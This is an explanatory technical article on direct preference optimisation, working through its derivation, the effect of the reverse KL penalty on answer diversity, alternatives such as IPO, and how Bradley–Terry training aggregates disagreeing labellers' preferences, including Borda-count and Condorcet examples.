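# Direct preference optimisation, its fixed divergence, and the alignment of language models with diverse human values

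## How DPO trains a language model from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model using pairs of answers in which the better one is marked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first version of ChatGPT. The two methods use the same kind of data and, under the same assumptions, are designed to produce the same model. DPO trains the model with a single classification loss, much like the one used to train a spam filter, and needs neither a separate model of what people like nor a reinforcement-learning loop.

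Developers normally apply DPO late in training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and then learns to answer prompts by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). SFT gives the model only examples of good answers, so developers then use DPO to train it on comparisons, which show what makes a slightly worse answer worse.

### Pairs, policies and rewards

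A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). For example, the prompt might be "Should I tell my manager that I'm looking for another job?" One answer weighs the risks, the other just says yes, and a labeller picks the first. The pair records only which answer the labeller picked, not how close the choice was, why they made it, or who they were.

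The policy, π, is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning and here means a probability distribution over answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y|x). This product is tiny for an answer of a few hundred tokens, so the formulas use logarithms. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The probability ratio is u = π/π_ref, so an answer with u = 2 is twice as likely as it was at the start of training.

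To get from comparisons to a training signal, both RLHF and DPO need an assumption about how people choose. They take it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also suits chess ratings. Every answer has a number r, its reward, and the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

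The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact. The reward r has no index for the person comparing the answers, so it is the same for everyone.

### The objective of RLHF

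RLHF works in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a second neural network that assigns r to any prompt and answer, by minimising −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the pairs. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

(average of r(x, y) over answers y from π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term rewards answers that score well. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the weight of this penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. Without the penalty, the policy would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if the score were unreliable. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied by preventing it from collapsing onto a few high-reward ones.

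KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions:

- Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the policy gives.
- Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of log(π_ref/π) over answers that the reference model gives.

The difference between the reverse and forward KL shows when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model gives. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is then 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). If the policy moves to 99.99% and 0.01%, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum of log 2, while the forward KL rises to 3.91 and has no upper limit. The reverse KL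 penalty for dropping an answer altogether is therefore finite. Both RLHF and the derivation of DPO use the reverse KL.

### From the objective to the loss

The objective of RLHF has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, and define a new distribution by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

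β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by β, the one with the higher reward is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the other under π*.

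This is no recipe for training, because nobody can compute Z(x). It runs over every possible answer, of every length. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers of a preference pair have the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) drops out:

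P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l)).

Here u is the probability ratio of the optimal policy. What remains is ordinary statistics. Put the policy under training in the place of π*, and adjust it until the choices in the data are as probable as possible. That means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l)).

The quantity β log u is the implicit reward that the policy assigns to an answer. It is positive if the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference model does, negative if less likely, and zero if the probability is unchanged, however good or bad the answer is. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written in this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, which affects neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal policy. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer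 a nonzero probability, since u is otherwise undefined.

The loss contains no KL term, but the divergence still determines the form of the implicit reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty for extra probability must be the same for every answer. For the reverse KL, that marginal penalty is β(log u + 1). The logarithm in the implicit reward is therefore the derivative of the reverse KL, up to a constant, and it is the only part of the loss that depends on the choice of divergence. Both directions of KL are f-divergences, and another member of that family would replace the logarithm with a different function of u.

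*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present only through the reference model. In RLHF, a developer samples answers from the policy and penalises each one for its distance from the reference model. DPO computes u only for the answers in its pairs. The two methods match at the optimum, given enough pairs to determine the rewards. With a finite set of pairs, the loss has no term for an answer outside those pairs, so that answer's probability changes only as a side effect of the updates to the network's weights.

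### One pair in numbers

Suppose that partway through training, the two models assign the following probabilities to the answers about the manager. Real answers would have far smaller probabilities, but these are easier to work with. The value of β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.020 | 0.040 |
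| Probability under the policy | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Probability ratio u | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| log u | 0.405 | −0.223 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log u) | 0.041 | −0.022 |

The difference between the implicit rewards is 0.063, so the policy's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(0.063), or 51.6%. The loss is −log 0.516 = 0.662. Training has reduced it slightly from log 2 = 0.693, its value at the start, when the policy and reference model were identical and both implicit rewards were zero.

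The policy in this example is still slightly more likely to give the rejected answer than the chosen one. DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered anyway, because its score depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A policy that doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one would have the same loss as a policy that halved the first and cut the second to an eighth, because the ratio between the two values of u is 4 in both cases.

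The direction of the next step comes from the gradient of the loss, which is

−β · σ(β log u(y_l) − β log u(y_w)) · (gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l)).

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(…) is a weight, equal to 0.48 for the pair in the table. It would be 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward were higher by 2, and 0.12 if the chosen answer's were higher by 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

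A small β also requires large changes in the answers' probabilities. For the predicted probability in this example to reach 90%, the implicit rewards must differ by log 9, about 2.2, so the values of log u must differ by 22. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The chosen answer's probability starts at 0.020 and can grow at most fiftyfold, so nearly all of that change would have to come from reducing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. In real answers, the change is spread over many tokens. If each answer is 200 tokens long, changing the probability of each token by five or six per cent is enough.

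### Where developers use it

In their course slides, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) date DPO's standard role in open models to 2024. Recipes such as Tülu 3's used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks where a program can check the result. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main focus, and in 2026 recipes began to split training across many specialist models.

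Several recent training pipelines still include DPO. In its announcement of Llama 4, quoted on the web page *llama 4*, Meta described a sequence of light SFT, online reinforcement learning and light DPO, and warned that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model". *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve conversation and instruction following. In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy's own answers, scored by a reward model, rather than from a fixed dataset. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar last step that takes the reward model's confidence into account, so a 55% preference changes the policy less than a strong one. NVIDIA used DPO in one branch of training for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) to improve the model's calls to external tools. Its later *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists verifiable rewards, software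 engineering and RLHF as reinforcement-learning stages, but not DPO.

Some of these pairs have little to do with anyone's values. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further imitation of reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made the Olmo model worse. The developers got a useful signal from the same traces by pairing each with a much poorer answer, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses that dataset, in which the poorer answers come from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. In such a dataset, the size of the model that wrote an answer decides which answer wins, so the pairs contain no disagreement between people. The question of diverse values arises when people's comparisons, or a reward model trained on them, decide which answer wins.

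### The complaint about diverse values

In *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty of aligning language models with diverse human values and criticise DPO for its "reliance on fixed divergence measures and limited feature transformations". The fixed divergence is the reverse KL. By limited features they mean that DPO compares answers only by their probabilities, which they say neglects meaning and quality. They propose adding kernels, embeddings and a choice of other divergences.

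Their formula for DPO is not the one derived above. They write it as the average of log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) minus an explicit reverse KL penalty, with no logistic function, and with the reference model only in the penalty. The two behave differently. Driving a rejected answer's probability to zero raises the first term of their formula without limit, while the reverse KL, as the example with two answers showed, charges only a finite price for it. Unless other pairs mark the same answer as chosen, the objective as written has no maximum. It also makes a change of divergence look like the exchange of one term for another, where in standard DPO it means changing the implicit reward inside the loss. The complaint doesn't depend on that formula, though, and it can be put against standard DPO. To get from a fixed divergence and limited features to a model that serves diverse values badly takes four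 premises:

1. The reverse KL determines the optimum towards which DPO trains.
2. The reverse KL narrows the range of answers that the trained model gives.
3. This narrowing drops the answers that people with minority values prefer.
4. Another divergence, or richer features of the answers, would keep them.

The derivation supports the claim about the optimum, though the reward, β and the reference model determine the optimum as much as the divergence does. The claim about narrowing is harder to support, because Rafailov and colleagues list preserving variety among the reasons for the penalty. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the loss of minority views to the assumption that all labellers share the same preferences, which skews the model towards the majority. That assumption enters with the single reward r of the Bradley–Terry model, before anyone chooses a divergence, so replacing the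 logarithm in the implicit reward would not remove it.

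## What the reverse KL penalty does to the range of answers

The usual argument that DPO narrows a model's answers relies on two terms from statistics, "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering". A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, which for a language model means a kind of answer it gives often. Statisticians call the reverse KL mode-seeking because a model fitted with it tends to settle on one peak. They call the forward KL mass-covering because a model fitted with it tends to spread over all of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes DPO's objective as "mode-seeking by construction". But both terms come from a setting that differs from DPO's in important ways.

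### A model that can fit only one peak

A simple example is a target distribution with two equal peaks, where half of the probability lies in a bell curve centred on −3 and half in one centred on +3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single bell curve, so it can't have two peaks. It could match the right-hand peak and miss the other, or it could be a wide curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16, that covers both peaks and the valley between them.

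| | Narrow curve on one peak | Wide curve over both |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(model‖target) | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Forward KL, KL(target‖model) | 8.31 | 0.46 |

The reverse KL averages over points drawn from the model. Many of the wide curve's points fall in the valley, where the target has very little probability, and each of them adds a lot to the divergence. The narrow curve puts hardly any points there, and missing half of the target adds only about log 2. The forward KL averages over points drawn from the target. Half of those lie on the peak where the narrow curve has almost no probability, so the narrow curve's forward KL is large.

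This picture assumes that the model is too rigid to match the target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model can adjust the probability of every outcome separately, both directions of KL have the same best fit, which is the target itself. A language model is much closer to that case than to a single bell curve, since it can assign almost any pair of probabilities to two unrelated answers to a prompt.

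The picture also requires a fixed target, but in RLHF the target changes with the choice of penalty. The penalty measures the distance from π_ref, whereas the target distribution is π*, which depends on the reward, β and the reference model. Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL in the penalty produces a different π*.

Some researchers think the old intuition still applies. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL to its target, so the policy concentrates on some high-probability regions and neglects others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls the reverse KL mode-seeking and presents the choice of divergence as an overlooked remedy for lost diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues agree about the direction of each step, showing that the gradient of the RLHF objective is a gradient of the reverse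 KL from the policy to π*.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kruszewski and colleagues use an explicit target distribution that removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. The formula for π* gives nearly the same distribution if every right answer has a reward of 1, every wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is close to zero. The two sides still disagree about whether training reaches that distribution or ends up covering only part of it.

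This argument about the path of training is weaker for DPO, which takes no samples from the policy. Its loss fits predicted choices to recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising a forward KL over the two possible outcomes of each comparison, rather than a reverse KL to π*. The reverse KL enters only through the logarithm in the implicit reward, so we should look for its effect at the optimum.

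### How much variety the optimum keeps

Dividing the formula for π* at one answer by the formula at another removes the constant Z(x):

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the reference model gives two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and people like them equally, the exponent is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays at nine to one whatever β is. The penalty keeps the rarer answer but doesn't make it more likely, even when β is lowered to give the policy more freedom.

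Suppose the rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer would win 52.5% of comparisons, which is a very slight preference. The table gives the rarer answer's share at the optimum, counting only these two answers.

| β | Equal rewards | Rarer answer better by 0.1 | Rarer answer worse by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

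At β = 0.01, an answer that wins 47.5% of comparisons practically disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. DPO's usual β of 0.1 is far milder, but a reward gap of 1, where the better answer wins 73% of comparisons, still multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 22,000.

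If the answer with the lower reference probability has the higher reward, the optimal policy makes the two answers equally likely at one value of β. For the answers in the table, that value is 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. Their formula gave equal probabilities at β = 0.132, and the more likely region under the trained policy did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

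The complaint's second premise, that the reverse KL penalty narrows the range of answers, is therefore largely backwards. Maximising the reward narrows the range, and the penalty limits that narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly takes this view, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare good outcomes earn more. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, but this formal guarantee is weak, since a probability of 0.0005% satisfies it.

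GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL. Under a forward KL penalty, they show, the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards this also keeps the ratio at nine to one. But if the rarer answer is better by 0.1 and β is 0.01, the formula leaves the commoner answer with 8.9%, against 0.04% under the reverse KL. A losing answer shrinks roughly in proportion to β in one case and exponentially in the other, so the direction does matter once rewards differ and the penalty is weak.

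### Training runs that collapsed

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the starting model's proportions. Unless that model almost never answered 2, the training process must have contributed to the collapse, which supports Kruszewski and colleagues.

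GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward and keeps the penalty. MARA gives every good answer the same base reward, that of the good answer the reference model gives most often. Each of the others also gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. If the reference model gives one good answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and β = 0.1, the rarer answer's bonus is 0.22 and the optimum becomes an even split. In many runs on the number task, models trained with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still followed the required format.

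A harder test used Qwen3-1.7B, real users' prompts and a reward model. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after training with a standard algorithm, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. On a measure of variety in meaning, every trained model scored below the starting model's 0.220, and MARA with the reverse KL scored lowest, at 0.186. The theory seems better supported than the remedy. All of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they apply to DPO only to the extent that the two methods share an optimum.

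### When one answer always wins

DPO has another weakness, largely unrelated to peaks, when one of two answers always wins. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever β is. Widening the gap between DPO's implicit rewards always reduces the loss further, and raising β doesn't change this.

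Such pairs are common in real data. An answer that appears in only one comparison has won either all of its comparisons or none. Even if 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts may keep the gap finite, but the loss for an individual pair does not limit the gap.

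Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite and the penalty effective. DPO loses that protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model, though developers can still limit the problem by stopping training early.

Azar and colleagues ran a toy test with three answers, a, b and c, and one comparison for each pair. Answer a beat both of the others, and b beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of β, ten times each, and DPO always converged on giving only a. They also report that DPO drives the probability of an answer with no recorded win to zero. They expect this to be the more common problem, because a small dataset will contain many answers that never won.

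They trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures success. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is the log-odds of winning, and on that scale an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning itself, which can't exceed 1. It keeps the reverse KL penalty, and its loss for a pair is

(log u(y_w) − log u(y_l) − 1/(2β))².

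The IPO loss is zero when the log-ratio of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by 1/(2β), and it rises on either side of this margin. With β = 0.1 the margin is 5, so training increases the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of 148 and no further. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO pushes that probability towards 100% at all three values of β.

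*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a fixed target margin trains the model too strongly on pairs where the two answers are close and too weakly on pairs where one is clearly better. Having several people label each pair reduces this problem. If a share p of labellers chose the first answer, the best margin under the squared loss is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is zero for an even split. But a pair with only one label still gets the full margin of 1/(2β).

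*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's margin may also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. In the earlier example about the manager, the reference model was twice as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one. With β = 1, IPO would raise the chosen answer's relative probability by a factor of only 1.65, so the rejected answer would remain more likely even at zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can fall together.

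Azar and colleagues identify a way in which DPO can lose answers altogether, though they did no experiments with language models. Their argument gives little support to the case against the reverse KL, because IPO fixes this problem without changing the divergence, and an infinite reward gap would overwhelm a forward KL penalty too.

### Measured losses of variety

The early measurements were of RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that it reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low entropy, meaning that probability is concentrated on few outputs, as a characteristic of RLHF models. Later papers disagreed about which stage of training was responsible. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one group found that variety in story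 writing fell most at the DPO stage, while another traced the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues compared training stages directly, using 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, turned each answer into an embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) and measured the average distance between the vectors. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 went through the same three stages with different data. The figures are percentages of the base model's average distance.

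| | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT, which has no KL penalty, accounts for most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. DPO removed almost six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little variety left to lose, because it had learned from the reasoning traces of only two other models. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources and restored part of the lost variety. On a few maths and code tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

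In the same study, models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, kept 93% of the variety. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't by itself collapse a model within a realistic amount of training. But only 50–61% of these models' answers were correct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. When only correct answers were counted, 57–64% of the narrowing remained on maths tasks, but less than 10% remained on one of the coding tasks.

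The study's results therefore give little support to its description of DPO as mode-seeking by construction. Every DPO stage used the same divergence, yet the loss of diversity varied widely depending on the earlier training. Testing the description would require training otherwise identical models with different divergences.

### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

Training can make a model's answers more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On a story-writing task, a score that counts distinct sequences of words rose from 0.23 for the Olmo base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GX-Chen and colleagues found a smaller shift of the same kind in a test with users' prompts, where the standard algorithm raised the word-sequence score from 0.413 to 0.514 and lowered variety in meaning from 0.220 to 0.192.

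Variety of viewpoint is distinct from variety in meaning. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, but a classifier still detected many contradictions between its answers. These could reflect real differences of position or plain inconsistency. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't show which perspectives were lost.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured viewpoint directly, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards one end with SFT, DPO or RLHF, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had excluded from training. All three methods made the favoured view increasingly dominant when the prompt did not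 specify a view.

The models also became worse at taking the opposite view when told to. On most of the questions where a model failed to do this, it could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on identifying the answers restored much of the ability and left the default view mostly in place.

In the DPO runs, the favoured answer won every comparison by design. Azar and colleagues showed that the penalty stops constraining the model under this condition, but its strength still mattered over a limited number of steps. After the same number of steps, both DPO and RLHF models were harder to steer towards the opposing view when trained with a weaker reverse KL penalty than with a stronger one.

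## What DPO learns when the people who compare answers disagree

In the DPO runs of Dierking and colleagues, one view won every comparison. Human labellers rarely agree so completely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects that both used trained labellers.

Some of this disagreement is noise, as when a tired labeller misreads an answer or picks at random between two that seem equally good. The rest is preference heterogeneity, where different people or groups consistently prefer different answers. Asking the same person again helps to separate the two, because a settled preference, unlike noise, stays the same each time. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish them, and treats every departure from its single ranking of the answers as chance.

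Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting a single reward to conflicting judgments is aggregation as well as statistical estimation. It applies a rule that turns many people's comparisons into one ranking, and developers who use DPO adopt such a rule whether or not they meant to. The third premise of the complaint, that DPO's narrowing drops the answers minorities prefer, depends on what this rule does.

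### What a pluralistic model would do

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three senses in which a model can be pluralistic. The earlier question about telling a manager of a job search can illustrate them:

- Overton pluralism: a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views, here the case for openness and the case for silence.
- Steerable pluralism: the model takes a particular view when a user asks for it, for example that of someone who puts loyalty first.
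- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of people would advise silence, so do 60% of the answers.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a model that always gives the same balanced answer includes everyone's view, even though its answers never vary. Collapse onto one answer therefore harms minorities only if that answer leaves out their view. The arithmetic below applies most directly to distributional pluralism, because it concerns how often the model gives each of two opposed answers.

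### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reference model gives each answer half of the time, and many different people compare the two. Writing m for the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, DPO's average loss is

−0.6 · log σ(m) − 0.4 · log σ(−m).

It is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6, so m = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. With an even reference model, the earlier formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum then gives

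π(A)/π(B) = exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, and the policy gives A 98.3% of the time. The next table adds reference models that already favour one of the answers.

| β | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
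|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Only one of these settings is sure to reproduce a 60–40 split whatever the answers are. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that the optimum of RLHF matches the preferences in the reward model when β = 1 and the reference model gives all answers equally often. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme failure, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. A small β can cause it, and they note that at β = 0.1 any majority above 70% ends up with more than 99% of the answers. A reference model that almost never gives one of the answers can also cause it.

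Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by generating two random answers to each prompt in a dataset and comparing their probabilities under Llama-2-7B. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain this, because an answer's probability shrinks with every additional token. But this test compares single strings of text, and a view about the manager can be worded in millions of ways. The probability that the model expresses the view is the sum over all those wordings, so a lopsided ratio between two strings doesn't show that the model rarely expresses either view.

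Xiao and colleagues attribute this bias to the penalty and stress that even a perfect reward model would not remove it. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that everyone shares one reward. In the 60–40 example, the single reward preserves the proportions, since a gap of 0.405 represents the split exactly. The optimal policy then loses the split by dividing that gap by a small β. Xiao and colleagues note that without any penalty, even a 51–49 split would make the model give the first answer every time. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the same split would make it give the first answer 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also argue that replacing the reverse KL with another f-divergence does not remove the reference model's influence.

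Two practical details change these figures. Xiao and colleagues point out that learned rewards are often badly calibrated, in which case β may partly correct them. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote among labellers before training and discard the size of the majority as noise. A 60–40 split in favour of A then enters the data as a win for A every time. Azar and colleagues analysed this case, in which the optimum gives B a probability of zero at any β.

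### Two populations with the same data

Two different populations can produce the same comparison data. In one, everybody is close to indifferent between answers A and B and has a 60% chance of picking A each time. In the other, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. If 1,000 people make one comparison each, about 600 choose A in both cases. Any given policy then has the same DPO loss for both populations, so training leads to the same model.

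Giving A 98.3% of the time does almost no harm to the indifferent population, but in the divided population it means that four people in ten almost always get an answer they reject. No change to the divergence can help, because the data lack the information needed to tell the two populations apart.

A second comparison from each person would supply some of the missing information. If people answered the same question twice, independently, members of the indifferent population would repeat their first choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and members of the divided population would always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and the share of each. Standard DPO would not use the link between a person's two comparisons, because its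 loss adds up the pairs without recording which ones came from the same person. Only methods that fit several sets of preferences use that link.

### Majorities that no reward can represent

With three answers, a single reward may be unable to represent even the majority preferences. Suppose three groups of equal size rank A, B and C as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
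| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Two-thirds of the population holds each of these preferences. To fit all three, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Each person's preferences are consistent, and the contradiction arises only when they are combined. This is a Condorcet cycle, a term from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

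If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, as it would if nobody had any preference. It predicts 50% for every comparison, even though each one has a two-thirds majority. The optimal policy is then identical to the reference model.

### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each answer. Halpern and colleagues extend the result to the trained policy, showing that at the optimum the answers with the highest Borda counts have the highest probability ratio u.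 The Borda count therefore determines which answers DPO makes more likely, with β controlling the size of the change.

Borda count can give a different result from majority rule when a third answer, C, is added to the 60–40 example. If the 60% who prefer A to B rank C last, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last, B wins the Borda count even though a majority prefers A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
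|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest count even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the answers equal probability, this makes B about 21 times as likely as A. When people compared only A and B, A was 58 times as likely as B. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, so the reversal comes entirely from including C, which nobody ranks first.

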